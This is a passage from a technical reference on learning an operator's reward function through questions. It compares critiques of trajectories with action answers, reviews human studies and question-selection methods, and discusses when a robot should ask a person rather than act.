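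The calculation also takes a lot of computation. For every state-action pair in every candidate, ARC runs two new sampling chains, one for each label, and every step of a chain requires solving a planning problem. Ten candidates of eight steps each would need 160 chains. Cui and Niekum found 12,000 samples per chain sufficient for an 8×8 grid. With that many samples, ARC would have to solve about 1.9 million planning problems for one question, by this reference's own estimate. This helps explain why ARC was so slow in Brown and colleagues' tests.

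Cui and Niekum proposed faster samplers and approximate planning as remedies. An agent with a short list of candidate reward functions could skip the sampling chains and compute the exact update from stored Q-values, using $p$ or $1-p$ as the probability of each label.

### When faultless actions are predicted to be bad

The probability $p$ is a good model of how an operator chooses an action, but it is much less suitable for modeling how an operator judges one.

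Suppose the library is diagonally across an open square, so going north and going east are equally good first moves, and both are far better than going south or west. Each of the good moves has a $p$ of about 0.5. If the robot goes north, ARC predicts that the operator will mark the move as bad half the time, although nothing is wrong with it. If all four moves are equally good, $p$ is 0.25 and the predicted chance of "bad" is 0.75. Raising α does not help, because actions with the same Q-value have equal probability at any α.

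The problem arises because softmax probabilities add up to 1 over all the actions. This is right for a choice, where the operator names exactly one action. But several actions can be optimal at once, as Cui and Niekum themselves point out, and if two actions are certain to be optimal, their probabilities of being optimal add up to 2.

This distorts what the agent learns. Suppose north and east are tied for best under one reward function, while only north is best under another. An accurate operator would call north good in both cases, so the label should not change their relative odds. Under ARC, however, the probability of "good" is 0.5 for the first function and nearly 1 for the second, so each such label doubles the odds of the second. After eight steps north across the square, all marked good, those odds have been multiplied by 256, in favour of a preference the operator may not have.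 (This calculation is this reference's own.) The same shift would be justified for an action query, because an operator indifferent between north and east would not name north eight times in a row.

Lowering α to allow for careless labels causes a problem even without ties, because it also makes ARC expect a harsher operator. With four actions, one of which is better than the others by 1, $p$ for the best action is 0.475 at α = 1, so ARC expects "bad" slightly more often than "good". At α = 0, where the operator labels at random, ARC expects her to mark three actions in four as bad.

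Cui and Niekum's tests do not show how much this matters. They set α to 200, which avoids the problem with low values but not the one with ties. In a simulated task of placing an object on a table, one of the four reward functions had tied best actions in several states. ARC still learned good policies on average, but they reported results for the four functions together, so any harm from the ties would be hard to see.

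### Models of what is acceptable

Judah and colleagues had already addressed ties in 2010. They assume that in each state the operator has a set of actions she considers equally good and better than all the rest. The agent's policy gets credit for the total probability it gives the set, however that is divided among the actions. If she marks both north and east as good, any mixture of the two scores the same. If she marks only north, the agent treats east as having an even chance of belonging to the set, so it still favours north, but less strongly than if east were wrong.

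An agent that learns a reward function could use the same idea. For each candidate reward function, it would find the set of best actions and predict "good" for any of them, apart from a small error rate. However, this rule treats an action just short of the best as fully wrong.

Baur and colleagues have a more gradual model, which they use for emergency stops. The chance that the operator stops the agent depends on the gap between the action taken and the best one available:

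$$\Delta_r(s,a) = \max_{a'} Q^*(s,a',r) - Q^*(s,a,r)$$

For a single step, the operator lets the agent continue with probability $e^{-\lambda\Delta}$, where Δ is the action's gap from the best action and a larger λ means a less forgiving operator. Actions tied for best all have a gap of zero, so she never stops the agent for taking one of them.

The table applies the three rules to a state with four actions, with α = λ = 5 and an error rate of 5%. The adaptation of the stop model to "good" labels and the calculations in the table are original to this reference.

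| The action, and the Q-values of all four | ARC | Set of best actions | Gap to the best |
|---|---|---|---|
| The only best one (1, 0, 0, 0) | 0.98 | 0.95 | 1 |
| One of two tied for best (1, 1, 0, 0) | 0.50 | 0.95 | 1 |
| One of four tied (1, 1, 1, 1) | 0.25 | 0.95 | 1 |
| A close second (1, 0.9, 0, 0) | 0.37 | 0.05 | 0.61 |
| Clearly wrong (1, 0, 0, 0) | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

The gap rule gives the most plausible predictions here, but it assumes the supervisor never mislabels an optimal action. Carelessly labeling one optimal action "bad" would permanently rule out the true reward function, so an agent using this rule would also need an error rate.

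Other models compare behaviour with a threshold instead of with the best alternative. In Baur and colleagues' model of ratings, the operator gives a trajectory a higher grade when its total reward, plus some noise, passes a threshold. With only two grades, there is a single threshold, and trajectories above it are rated "good". The threshold must depend on the circumstances, though. If roadworks block both the path and the lawn, even the best delivery will be late, and a fixed threshold would lead the agent to expect a "bad" rating for a route that nobody could improve.

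*Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (2025) lets the threshold for "good enough" vary with the prompt. It models people who choose among a language model's responses and may reject them all. In *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose* (2026), a user accepts or rejects an AI system's change to a design, and the threshold is the value of leaving the design as it was. The threshold shifts more when the proposal is further from the current design, to allow for the difficulty of evaluating it. On the campus, this would suggest comparing a proposed route with the robot's usual one.

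*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) treats praise and punishment as a choice between what the robot did and what the person expected it to do. The probability of praise rises with the reward of the robot's behaviour and falls with the reward of the expected behaviour. If the robot does exactly what the person expected, the two rewards are equal and the predicted chance of praise is 0.5. If the person expects the best possible route, the predicted chance can never exceed 0.5. This model therefore has much the same difficulty with faultless behaviour as ARC, and it also requires the agent to know what the person expected. Jeon and colleagues warn that when the agent has to guess which alternatives a person had in mind, a wrong guess can lead it to infer the wrong reward.

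### One misplaced cut, several wrong labels

ARC multiplies the probabilities of all the labels in a critique, which assumes that the labels are independent given the reward function. But the operator divides the steps into segments and gives each segment one label, so a single mistake can mislabel several steps.

Suppose that she places a cut three steps late and the first three moves across a lawn end up in the good segment. Take two candidate reward functions, with two actions at each step. Under one, crossing is better by 1, and under the other it is worse by 1. With α = 2, each wrong label multiplies the odds in favour of crossing by $e^2$, or about 7.4. The three together multiply them by 403, as if she had approved of the lawn on three separate occasions. At α = 200, even one wrong label would be practically impossible to outweigh. Cui and Niekum could use that value because their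 simulated operator made no mistakes. (The figures are this reference's own.)

Even an attentive operator may divide the trajectory in the wrong place, because the labeling rule is unnatural. Suppose a robot should have stayed on the path but turned onto the grass. The turn was a mistake, but once the robot is on the lawn, driving straight off the other side may be its best option, and those moves are then good by Cui and Niekum's definition. An operator who dislikes wheels on the grass will probably mark the entire crossing as bad. The robot would then treat several correct moves as mistakes, and might conclude that it should have turned back halfway.

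The operator may also judge the robot against its past behaviour, as the dog trainers did. She might then mark the lawn as good while the robot is still driving through flower beds, and as bad once it has learned to avoid them. ARC treats the two labels as independent and multiplies $p$ by $1-p$. This product is highest when $p$ is 0.5, so the two labels together favour reward functions under which the lawn is exactly as good as one other route.

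Treating a segment as a single observation is one way to avoid counting a slip several times. Jeon and colleagues suggest a model in which marking a segment means choosing it over all other segments of the same length in that trajectory. The operator makes one choice, so the agent updates once. However, the choice only compares parts of the same drive, and the best part of a terrible drive may still be bad.

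Baur and colleagues' stop model also uses one signal for a stretch of behaviour. The chance of a stop depends on the gaps at all the steps so far, with earlier steps weighted less, so the agent can attribute a stop partly to earlier steps without assuming that the operator judged every move.

Losey and O'Malley's *Including Uncertainty when Learning from Human Corrections* (2018) handles corrections similarly. The person changes the robot's trajectory instead of labelling it, and the new trajectory only has to be better than the original. The robot compares the feature totals of the two trajectories, such as how long each keeps a cup of coffee above a laptop, and treats the corrected totals as one noisy measurement. A correction that moves twenty points along the route therefore counts as one measurement rather than twenty. Unlike the label "bad", a correction also shows the robot how to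 change its trajectory, but the operator has to work out a better route herself.

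## Critiques compared with action answers

A critique gives the agent several labels at once, but each label contains less information than an action answer would. Cui and Niekum measured this trade-off in simulation by comparing ARC with AS, which uses action queries, and with a baseline that requests critiques of random trajectories.

### ARC against Active Sampling

Most tests used gridworlds of 64 cells, where each cell had random features and the operator's reward was a random weighting of them. There were 100 grids for each feature count (8, 16, 32 and 48). In every round, ARC and the random baseline showed the operator one trajectory of up to eight steps. AS does not produce trajectories, so Cui and Niekum had it pick the eight states where its uncertainty was highest and gave it the best action in each. Each round therefore gave AS eight action answers and ARC up to eight labels.

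After four rounds, ARC's average policy loss was about midway between AS's and the random baseline's. After twelve rounds it was very close to AS's, and lower in the grids with fewer features. Cui and Niekum had expected ARC to do worse at first because it uses its current belief to predict which trajectory will be informative, and that belief is poor early on. The belief becomes accurate sooner in simpler grids.

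The ranking changes when loss is plotted against the operator's effort instead of the number of rounds. In the grids with 48 features, ARC had the lowest loss for a given effort. Cui and Niekum counted a cut, a label or an action answer as one unit each, and a repeat of an earlier answer as a tenth of a unit. An eight-step critique needed about two cuts, while a round of AS took up to eight units. ARC's lead therefore depends heavily on the assumption that placing a cut takes no more effort than naming an action. If a cut counted as four units, a round of either method would take about the same effort (this reference's own arithmetic), and AS would be ahead for most of the test.

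In the other task, a robot learned where to put an object on a table relative to two others. It could move its hand in eight directions or keep it still, and 32 yes-or-no features described each position. Cui and Niekum ran the task 100 times for each of four reward functions. After about five rounds, ARC had a lower loss than both alternatives, even when Cui and Niekum compared them by rounds instead of effort.

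They give two reasons. The task is small, so a few labels make ARC's predictions roughly accurate, and ties in one of the reward functions put AS at a disadvantage. An action answer names only one of the tied actions, so AS does not learn about the others, and its uncertainty about the reward rose after the seventh round. Part of this may be an artefact of the simulated operator. If a program always names the same one of two tied actions, the answer model treats the repetition as evidence that this action is better. A person with no preference would probably name the other one sometimes.

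All these tests used a computed optimal policy as the operator, so they did not capture the effects of a person tiring or losing track of a trajectory. In one test, Cui and Niekum added errors to up to 40% of the labels, but only for ARC, so the result does not show which kind of question is more robust to mistakes.

The tests also did not include EMG. AS ignores how serious a mistake would be, so it is a fairly weak representative of action queries when performance is measured by policy loss. The tests show that critiques can compete with action queries chosen by uncertainty, but an agent that chose its action queries by their value might have done better than both.

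### What a label leaves out

Some arithmetic helps explain the early lead of AS. The calculations in this section are original to this reference and assume a reliable operator and exactly one best action in each state.

Suppose there are four actions and the agent assigns each the same probability of being the best. An action answer then carries 2 bits. A label on one proposed action carries only 0.811 bits, because the agent assigns "bad" a probability of 75%. Eight independent labels carry 6.49 bits, about as much as 3.2 action answers, but a round of AS supplied eight action answers.

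The gap narrows as the agent improves. Let $p$ be the probability that the proposed action is the best one, and suppose that the other three share the remaining probability equally. Then

$$\text{bits in an action answer} = \underbrace{H(p)}_{\text{bits in a label}} + (1-p)\log_2 3$$

where $H(p)$ is the entropy of a yes-or-no question with probability $p$ of "yes". The last term is what the operator adds by naming the right action when the proposed one is wrong. If the agent is right with probability 0.9, a label carries 0.469 bits and an action answer 0.627. Eight labels are now worth about six action answers, which fits the way ARC caught up in later rounds.

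The calculation does not match the result of the object-placing task. With nine possible moves, an action answer initially carries 3.17 bits and a label only 0.50, so AS should have had a larger advantage there than in the grids. But ARC did better, which suggests that ties, or overlap between answers, mattered more than the number of bits per answer.

Overlap affects both methods. Eight labels along one lawn mostly repeat the same information about grass. An operator who never makes more than two cuts can label eight steps in only 58 ways, which lowers the limit to 5.86 bits. AS chose its eight states all at once, so it could not use the first answer to pick the second state and may have asked about several neighbouring cells that raised the same issue. ARC allows for some of the overlap because it assumes a label for each step before it scores the next.

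The number of bits in an answer is also a poor guide to how much better the agent will act. Suppose that any wrong action incurs a loss of 1. At the start, the agent picks one of four actions and is wrong three times out of four, so its expected loss is 0.75. An action answer reduces this to zero. If the agent proposes an action and the supervisor labels it "good", the loss is also zero, but after "bad" the agent still has to guess among the other three. The label therefore reduces the expected loss by only 0.25, to 0.5. When the agent is right with probability 0.9, an action answer reduces the expected loss by 0.1 and a label by 0.033. In both cases the label reduces the loss by a third as much as the action answer, although it carries 41% of the action answer's bits in the first case and 75% in the second.

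With only two actions, a critique is equivalent to an action answer, because "bad" for one action means "take the other". The more actions the agent can choose from, the more it loses by not being told which one the operator wants.

Critiques can still be the better use of the operator's effort. For eight independent labels, the expected number of cuts is $7 \times 2p(1-p)$, and the operator must also label the first segment good or bad.

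| | Four actions equally likely | Proposed action right with probability 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Value of an action answer | 0.75 | 0.10 |
| Value of a label | 0.25 | 0.033 |
| Effort for an eight-step critique (cuts plus first label) | 3.6 | 2.3 |
| Value per unit of effort, action answers | 0.75 | 0.10 |
| Value per unit of effort, critique | 0.55 | 0.12 |

Action answers are the better choice at the start, but critiques become slightly better once the agent is usually right. By then there is a 43% chance that all eight steps are good, in which case the operator can approve the whole route with one word.

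The table leaves out the time the operator spends watching. At the later stage, the critique is worth as much as 2.7 action answers and already takes 2.3 units of effort, so it loses its advantage if watching eight steps takes more than 0.4 units. But action queries also take uncounted effort, because the operator has to take in each state before she can answer, and AS may jump from the loading bay to the hospital and back. If looking at a state takes as much effort as answering, the break-even point for watching the trajectory rises to about 3.1 units. The more efficient kind of question therefore depends on how quickly people can follow a moving robot compared with a series of snapshots.

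### Studies with people

In *Designing Robot Learners that Ask Good Questions*, Cakmak and Thomaz (2012) timed both a robot's questions and people's answers. Eighteen people taught a humanoid robot called Simon to pour cereal, add salt to a salad and pour a soft drink. They demonstrated each skill twice by moving its arm by hand, and then the robot asked two prepared questions. For the cereal, it performed a motion and asked whether this was right (a label question). For the salt, it held its arm in a new starting position and asked for a demonstration. For the drink, it asked about a feature of the task, such as whether it could pour from different heights.

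| Kind of question | Seconds for the robot to ask | Seconds for the person to answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label | 14.1 | 3.3 | 17.4 |
| Demonstration | 7.4 | 24.1 | 31.4 |
| Feature | 9.6 | 7.2 | 16.7 |

People answered label questions about seven times as fast as demonstration requests, but the whole exchange for a label question still took a little over half as long as for a demonstration. Watching the robot took up four fifths of the time for a label question. (The totals and ratios were calculated for this reference.) These figures depend on how fast this robot moved, and each label covered a complete, uncut motion. Giving a demonstration is also much more work than naming a single action. The study therefore can't supply the missing costs for ARC, but it shows how misleading it can be to count only the time spent answering.

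Ten of the 18 participants found label questions the easiest to answer, five chose feature questions, and three chose demonstrations, a difference that could be due to chance. Participants were evenly divided on which questions taught the robot most. The only clear result was that 13 participants thought the feature questions seemed smartest. Each kind of question was always paired with the same skill, so these opinions may partly reflect differences between the skills, such as those involving cereal and salt.

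Most people answered the label questions with a plain yes or no, which sometimes hid a condition. One wrote afterwards, "I said yes, but that would only work for a full box of cereal." The robot would have learned to pour in a way that fails with a half-empty box. But one label question showed a valid way of pouring that no participant had demonstrated, probably because the arm was hard to move into that position. A robot that relies on demonstrations may never learn that such a motion is allowed.

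In another experiment, *The Human Experience in Interactive Machine Learning* (Feigh and Krening, 2018) directly compared critiques with instructions about what to do. Twenty-four people with little or no experience of machine learning trained two agents by voice to find an injured person in a simple grid and take him to the exit while avoiding radiation. One agent learned from comments on what it had just done, such as "that's a bad idea", and the other followed instructions such as "move left". Each participant trained both agents for as long as they liked, with the order balanced across participants, and then rated the experience.

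Overall, the participants found the instructed agent less frustrating and more intelligent than the critiqued one. One said of the critiqued agent, "I felt powerless to direct future actions," and mentioned watching it jump into the radioactive pit. Critiques come after the action, so the operator sees every mistake before she can object. The robot could avoid making these mistakes in front of her by showing her a planned or simulated route, as ARC can, instead of driving it.

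The two agents differed in more than the kind of feedback they received. In *Newtonian Action Advice* (Krening and Feigh, 2019), the instructed agent obeys at once, follows each instruction for several steps and repeats it whenever it returns to the same state. A later instruction replaces an earlier one. The critiqued agent used Policy Shaping, an existing method that treats "good" and "bad" as information about which action to choose. In a second experiment by Feigh and Krening, another 24 people trained four versions of an instructed agent. They found the version that followed each instruction for five steps less frustrating than the others, one of which obeyed only some of the time. People evidently like giving instructions partly because the agent responds promptly and obeys.

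Krening and Feigh also replaced the human with a program and converted its instructions into critiques. The critique was positive if the agent took the action the program would have advised and negative otherwise. This conversion discards the information about which other action was right. They report that, for equivalent human input, the instructed agent did better than the critiqued one on both reward and frustration.

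A third study, *Human Engagement Providing Evaluative and Informative Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2020), separates evaluative advice, which judges the agent's last action, from informative advice, which suggests its next one. Both supplement the agent's ordinary learning from rewards. The study reports that people who gave informative advice were more accurate, helped the agent for longer and gave more advice in each attempt at the task. These findings cast some doubt on the claim that critiques are less of a burden, because an operator who saves effort by stopping early also gives the agent less help.

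None of these experiments tested ARC's kind of critique, where the operator reviews a whole trajectory and divides it into segments. The people in the radiation game also volunteered their instructions in real time, whereas a semi-autonomous agent chooses what to ask. The people could see the entire map and usually knew the best route, which favours instructions. Critiques might work better when an operator can recognise a good plan but could not have devised one, but the studies do not settle this.

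### The best question with a fixed number of answers

In his 2016 thesis, Cohn went beyond comparing two fixed formats and asked which question is most valuable when the agent can ask anything but the operator can give at most $k$ different answers. He proved that, when the agent looks only one question ahead, a best question always offers the operator a choice among $k$ ways for the agent to behave.

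A short argument shows why. (It is this reference's own reconstruction, and it assumes that the operator always picks the option that is best by her true reward function.) Take any question with $k$ answers, and let $\pi_1,\dots,\pi_k$ be the policies that the agent would adopt after each answer. Now suppose that the agent shows her those policies and asks which she prefers. For every reward function $r$ that she might have, she picks the best of them, so

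$$\sum_{i=1}^{k} P(i \mid r)\, V_r^{\pi_i} \;\le\; \max_i V_r^{\pi_i}$$

The left side is the value the agent can expect from the original question, and the right side is the value it gets from the choice. An average can't exceed the largest value in it, so the choice is at least as good, whatever the original question was about.

In the example of the shortcut across two lawns, from the section on scoring questions, asking about either lawn alone was worthless. Asking "Shall I take the shortcut or the path?" is worth 0.25, because with probability 0.25 the supervisor would choose the shortcut and the robot would gain 1. This question has only two possible answers, like the question about a single lawn, but it is worth as much as asking about both lawns.

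The result implies that a question of the form "Was this move good?" can't be worth more than the best choice between two ways of behaving, because it has only two answers, "good" and "bad". That choice resembles a comparison of two trajectories, but in Cohn's form the options are plans that the agent is ready to carry out, and the answer determines what it does next. An agent that selects comparisons for their information may show two routes that it would never take, such as one through a flower bed and one down the library steps.

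The theorem limits the number of answers but doesn't account for the work each one takes. Naming a turn at a junction and choosing a policy for the whole campus can both mean picking one of four answers, but choosing the policy could take the operator the rest of the morning. An eight-step critique has 256 possible patterns of labels. The theorem's counterpart would be a menu of 256 plans, which the operator could not read, but she can easily critique a route by cutting it in two places.

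An agent may also be unable to ask the ideal question, perhaps because its interface only accepts action answers. In Cohn's method for this case, Wishful Query Projection, the agent first works out which ways of behaving it would ideally ask the operator to choose between. It then picks, from the questions it can ask, the one that would best help it predict her choice. One version measures this by how much the answer would reduce the entropy of her predicted response to the ideal question.

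For example, the robot might want to know whether to take the shortcut or the path, but only be able to ask for the best action in one state. It would then favour states whose answers help it make that choice, and ignore the jetty however uncertain it was about jetties. The method avoids much of the planning that makes EMG slow. Cohn found that it selects questions of nearly the highest possible value if the available set covers a balanced range and contains some valuable questions. It would help little if none were valuable, as when the robot can only ask about fountains.

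### Agents that choose the kind of question

If action answers are worth more at first and critiques later, an agent should be able to switch between them. To do so, it needs a reward belief that both kinds of answer can update and a common scale for their value. The models of Jeon and colleagues and of Baur and colleagues provide such a belief by turning several kinds of feedback into evidence about one reward function. Callaghan's agent uses information gain as the common scale, picking the most informative of four kinds of question. As the calculations above show, information gain can overstate how much labels improve the agent's decisions.

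A simpler approach is to fix the order in advance. In DemPref, a method Bıyık describes in his thesis, the operator first gives a few rough demonstrations, which the robot uses to form an initial belief about her reward function. The robot then refines that belief by asking her to compare pairs of trajectories. This order makes good use of both formats because even clumsy demonstrations can quickly narrow a vague belief, and the robot can then choose comparisons that address what is still unclear.

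Bullard, Thomaz and Chernova, in *Towards Intelligent Arbitration of Diverse Active Learning Queries*, compared asking different types of question in a fixed order with letting the agent choose. The agent had to learn to sort the things it needed for making lunch into main dishes, snacks, fruit and drinks. It could ask for an example of a category, ask what a particular object was, or ask once which features were useful for telling the categories apart. The fixed orders all began with the question about features. The flexible agent simulated the likely answers to each possible question to estimate how much the question would improve its classifiers, and asked only if it expected an improvement.

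The strategies that mixed the three kinds of question learned more efficiently than two baselines that used only one kind. The flexible agent did at least as well as the fixed strategies in both tasks, and significantly better in the one where objects changed form over time, such as a banana that started in a bunch and ended up sliced. The fixed strategies asked a question at every turn and used up their questions on bananas that all looked alike, while the flexible agent saved some for later. The tests measured how well the agent classified objects in sets of images, so they support mixing kinds of question in general but don't show which mixture would be best for learning an operator's reward function.

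Comparing kinds of question also requires an estimate of how much effort each takes from the operator, and the evidence is thinnest on this point. Cui and Niekum assumed their figures, and Cakmak and Thomaz measured theirs for one robot and three kitchen tasks. A designer could have the campus robot record how long its operator takes over each kind of question, including the time she spends watching, and divide the expected value by that time, so that the estimate is at least based on the person answering.

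### Answers that state a rule

The operator could also state a general rule, such as "Stay off the grass unless the parcel is urgent", instead of giving an action answer or a label for one state. People seem to find such answers useful when they are learning themselves. In another experiment by Cakmak and Thomaz, 12 people watched two videos of each of four simple tasks and then asked an instructor whatever they wanted before trying the tasks. On average they asked about 41 questions in 25 minutes. Of these, 82% were about a general feature of the task, such as whether the colour of a piece mattered, 14% were about whether something they had done was right, and 4% were requests for a demonstration.

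Odom and Natarajan (2016), in *Active Advice Seeking for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, built an agent that asks for advice about a group of states at once. In their example, a car asks what to do at yellow lights in general rather than at one particular light. The expert replies with a set of preferred actions and a set of actions to avoid. She might prefer braking, rule out accelerating and leave steering open, because the driver may be about to turn right. The reply combines an action answer with a critique, and it allows ties between actions.

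The agent, called ADVISE, works as follows:

1. It starts with demonstrations, some of which contain mistakes, and learns a first reward function from them.
2. It groups together states in which the demonstrator acted similarly.
3. It scores each state by a weighted sum of two entropies. One measures how inconsistent the demonstrated actions were, and the other how undecided the agent's present policy is. The score of a group is the average over its states.
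4. It asks about the group with the highest score.
5. It learns a new reward function, with a penalty if any avoided action has a higher value than a preferred one in that group, and returns to step 3.

Odom and Natarajan tested this in two small navigation worlds and a 256-state simulation of traffic lights at two junctions. For the same number of questions, advice about groups of states improved the policy much faster than advice about single states. It also worked better than demonstrations alone when they flew a real drone past a series of waypoints, where 40% of the demonstrated actions were noisy.

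The gain depends on how the states are grouped. In the navigation worlds, over 90% of states were in a group where most of the others needed the same action, compared with 70% for the traffic lights. When Odom and Natarajan deliberately moved states into the wrong groups, performance fell because the advice then applied to states where it was wrong. For example, a campus robot that grouped lawns with football pitches would either keep off both or drive across both, even during a match. The simulated expert was always correct and gave the advice that suited most of the group. A person could take much longer to find that advice than to answer for one state, and counting questions does not measure this extra time.

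*SynAct* (Liu, Li and Klinkner, 2026) uses rules for agents built on large language models, the kind of AI model behind chatbots. It has such an agent attempt the same task eight times and looks for points where the agent reached the same state but took different actions. It scores each point by the mutual information between the action and the final outcome, which is how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. Nobody has to say which outcome is right to compute the score. If half of the robot's runs turned left and ended at the front door of the library while the other half turned right and ended at the bicycle sheds, the score would be 1 bit. If every run ended at the front door, the score would be 0, even if some turned left and others turned right.

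An expert then sees the highest-scoring points together and writes a rule of two to four lines, along with a description of the mistake the rule should prevent. The agent first tries a new task without the rule. If it fails and a check finds that mistake in the attempt, it tries again with the rule. This kept the rule from causing failures on tasks the agent could already do. When Liu and colleagues applied the rule to every database task, between 32 and 36 successes turned into failures.

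SynAct raised the success rate in all 16 combinations of four language models and four kinds of task, including database queries and shell scripts. The average gain was 8.3 percentage points after one round and 11.7 at the best round. But the expert was another AI model, Claude Opus, and nobody has tested whether human experts would write equally useful rules. The procedure also depends on detecting that the first attempt has failed, and a robot that has just crossed a lawn will not always find out that its operator minded.

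How the agent chose its decision points mattered less than the score's design would suggest. In an earlier series of tests, selection by outcome improved success by 12.5 points, compared with 8.2 for random selection and 6.8 for selection by uncertainty about the action. In the final version, the gains after one round were indistinguishable. This may be because the expert sees many decision points at once and writes about the mistakes they have in common, so a few uninformative examples do little harm. An operator who answers one question at a time cannot compensate for a badly chosen question in this way.

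Individual answers were still useful alongside rules. In a further test, the expert corrected single decisions while the agent was working. Adding the learned rule to these corrections improved success in 14 of the 16 combinations, by 5.1 points on average. The rule handled recurring mistakes, so the expert could use corrections for the rest. Similarly, a campus operator could say once that the lawns are off limits and save her later answers for cases such as a fire engine blocking the path.

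## Deciding whether to ask or to act

Once the campus robot has found its best question, it still has to decide whether to ask it. Researchers have proposed three rules for this. Under the first, the agent asks when the expected gain outweighs the burden on the operator. Under the second, it asks when it is unsure what to do. Under the third, it asks whenever it could not otherwise keep the risk of a serious mistake below some limit.

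### Expected gain as a maximum price

EMG comes in the same units as the reward, so the agent can compare it directly with a cost. Let $C(q)$ be what question $q$ costs the operator. In their 2010 paper, Cohn and colleagues have the agent pick the question with the highest net gain,

$$q^* = \arg\max_q \big(EMG(q) - C(q)\big),$$

and ask it only if $EMG(q^*) > C(q^*)$. The expected gain is therefore the highest price worth paying. In the example of the two junctions, the question about the hospital forecourt had an EMG of 2 and the one about the fountain 0.5. If a message costs the operator 1, the robot should ask about the forecourt and guess at the fountain.

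Cohn and colleagues measured how much the answer to one question improved an agent's result in two small simulated worlds. In the "tree", the agent makes two moves and ends in one of four places. The "grid" has nine cells, one of which is the goal. The agent could ask either how likely an action was to lead to each next state or what reward a state carried. The researchers drew 10,000 versions of each world from the agent's prior and repeated the experiment ten times.

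| World and kind of question | Maximum price if EMG chooses the question | Maximum price of a random question |
|---|---|---|
| Tree, transitions | 0.0202 | 0.0137 |
| Tree, rewards | 0.0576 | 0.0530 |
| Grid, transitions | 0.715 | 0.382 |
| Grid, rewards | 1.23 | 0.851 |

If a transition question in the grid carried a penalty of 0.5, the agent should ask the one selected by EMG but not a random one. Whether an agent should ask can therefore depend on how well it chooses its questions.

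A working agent can only estimate the gain from asking. For the transition question in the tree, its estimate averaged 0.0212, close to the measured 0.0202. But EMG assumes that the agent will learn nothing more after the answer. To break this assumption, Cohn and colleagues let the agent ask its question, then gave it answers it did not expect to one or two random questions. Its own question then added only 0.0164 with one extra answer and 0.0121 with two, but the agent still estimated a gain of 0.0212. With a penalty of 0.018 for asking, it would have asked in both cases and lost more than it gained.

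Much of the drop comes from duplication. The tree has six possible transition questions, so a random free answer has a one in six chance of duplicating the one the agent asked for. This alone would lower the gain from 0.0202 to 0.0168, and two free answers would lower it to 0.0135 (this reference's arithmetic). Answers can also overlap without being identical, because an agent that knows how well one action works has less need to know about the alternative. If the campus operator is about to send round a map of closed lawns, the robot should value a question about one lawn by what the answer would add to the map.

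EMG can also undervalue questions. In the earlier example of a shortcut across two lawns, each question had an EMG of zero, although the two answers together were worth 0.25. Cohn and colleagues found that when the agent could ask many questions, each one generally added less than the one before. With a fixed penalty per question, asking more questions beyond a certain point reduced the net value.

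### The calculation for a robot that has failed

*When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (Pathak and Krishna, 2026) applies the price rule to a simulated robot arm that has just failed at a task, for example by dropping an object. The robot can repair the suspected fault or first ask a person for the cause. The right repair carries a penalty of 1. A wrong repair adds 10, because the robot has to undo it and start again. Asking a question carries a penalty of 3. The person names the true cause with probability 0.80, gives an unhelpful answer with probability 0.15, and names a wrong cause with probability 0.05.

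If the robot's own diagnosis is right with probability $p$, the expected cost of acting is

$$p \times 1 + (1-p) \times 11 = 11 - 10p$$

If it asks, it pays for the question and then acts on the reply, falling back on its own diagnosis when the reply is unhelpful:

$$3 + 0.80 \times 1 + 0.15\,(11-10p) + 0.05 \times 11 = 6 - 1.5p$$

| Accuracy of the robot's diagnosis | Cost of acting | Cost of asking | Highest price worth paying for the question |
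|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 7.0 | 5.4 | 4.6 |
| 80% | 3.0 | 4.8 | 1.2 |

The last column is this report's addition. The robot should ask at 40% accuracy and act at 80%. Asking and acting cost the same at an accuracy of about 59%. This threshold rises to 82% if a question costs 1 and drops to 24% if it costs 6. If a question costs 10, the robot should never ask.

A robot may be able to get information more easily from its own sensors than from a person. In a simulation by Pathak and Krishna, a classifier using forces measured at the robot's wrist and gripper identified the cause of a dropped object 98.6% of the time, compared with 54.5% for the best classifier that used camera images. They therefore added a third option alongside asking and acting, which was to consult the robot's own sensors at a penalty of 0.5. When the penalty for asking a person was 6 or more, consulting the sensors was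 the best choice for four of the six AI models they tested for diagnosing the robot's failures.

The formula for asking assumes that the robot adopts whatever cause the person names. Under that assumption, if the robot's own accuracy is above 94%, asking does harm even with no penalty for asking, because the 5% of answers that the person gets wrong would replace better diagnoses (again this reference's own arithmetic). A Bayesian agent avoids this by weighing the answer against what it already believes.

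*To Ask or Not to Ask* (Pugnana, De Toni and colleagues, 2025) shows how much an agent can lose by handing a decision to an expert when it could ask her for information and decide itself. In the paper's example, an item belongs to one of four classes, and two yes-or-no facts together determine which. The agent knows one fact and the expert knows the other. Each alone is right half the time, and no rule for choosing between their two answers can do better. If the expert tells the agent her fact, the agent is always right. The paper proves that, for classification tasks like this one, the best rule is to ask when the expected reduction in error exceeds a threshold, which depends on how often the agent may ask.

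### Asking when confidence is low

Under the confidence rule, Chernova and Veloso's learner asks when it cannot confidently match an action to its current state, for instance because the state is too far from any in its training data. The rule requires neither a penalty for asking nor a reward function. As Cohn and colleagues point out, it relies on similar states calling for similar actions.

The rule leads to unnecessary questions when every action leads to the same next state. If the campus robot enters a lobby with three doors into the same hall, and its operator has used all three about equally often, the learner would give each door a probability of about one third. The robot would then stop and ask, although no answer could improve the delivery. The rule can also prevent useful questions. At the hospital forecourt, a robot that is 90% sure of its turn doesn't ask if the threshold is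 80%, although the answer is worth 2.

The two rules can lead to the same decisions if the costs of a mistake and of a question never change. The 59% threshold for the failed robot is a confidence threshold, provided that its confidence matches its accuracy. But the right threshold changes with the cost of a mistake. If a question still costs 3, the threshold would be 91% by this reference's calculation if a wrong repair cost an extra 100, and only 6% if it cost an extra 4. An agent with one fixed threshold would ask too often about trivial matters and too rarely about serious ones.

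Many later systems measure confidence by training several copies of the agent and checking how much their actions differ. Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism*, show two ways this method failed in a driving simulator. When the car in front suddenly turned right, the expert would have taken over, but the copies agreed too closely to trigger a request. On a curve the agent had already mastered, the copies still disagreed enough to trigger one.

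Their alternative, the Adaptive Intervention Mechanism (AIM), learns to predict when the expert would step in. She watches the first two drives and intervenes as she sees fit. From then on, AIM maintains a score $Q(s,a)$ for each action in each state:

1. Where the expert has shown an action, AIM trains the score of that action towards −1.
2. If the agent's present policy would do something clearly different there, AIM trains the score of the agent's action towards +1.
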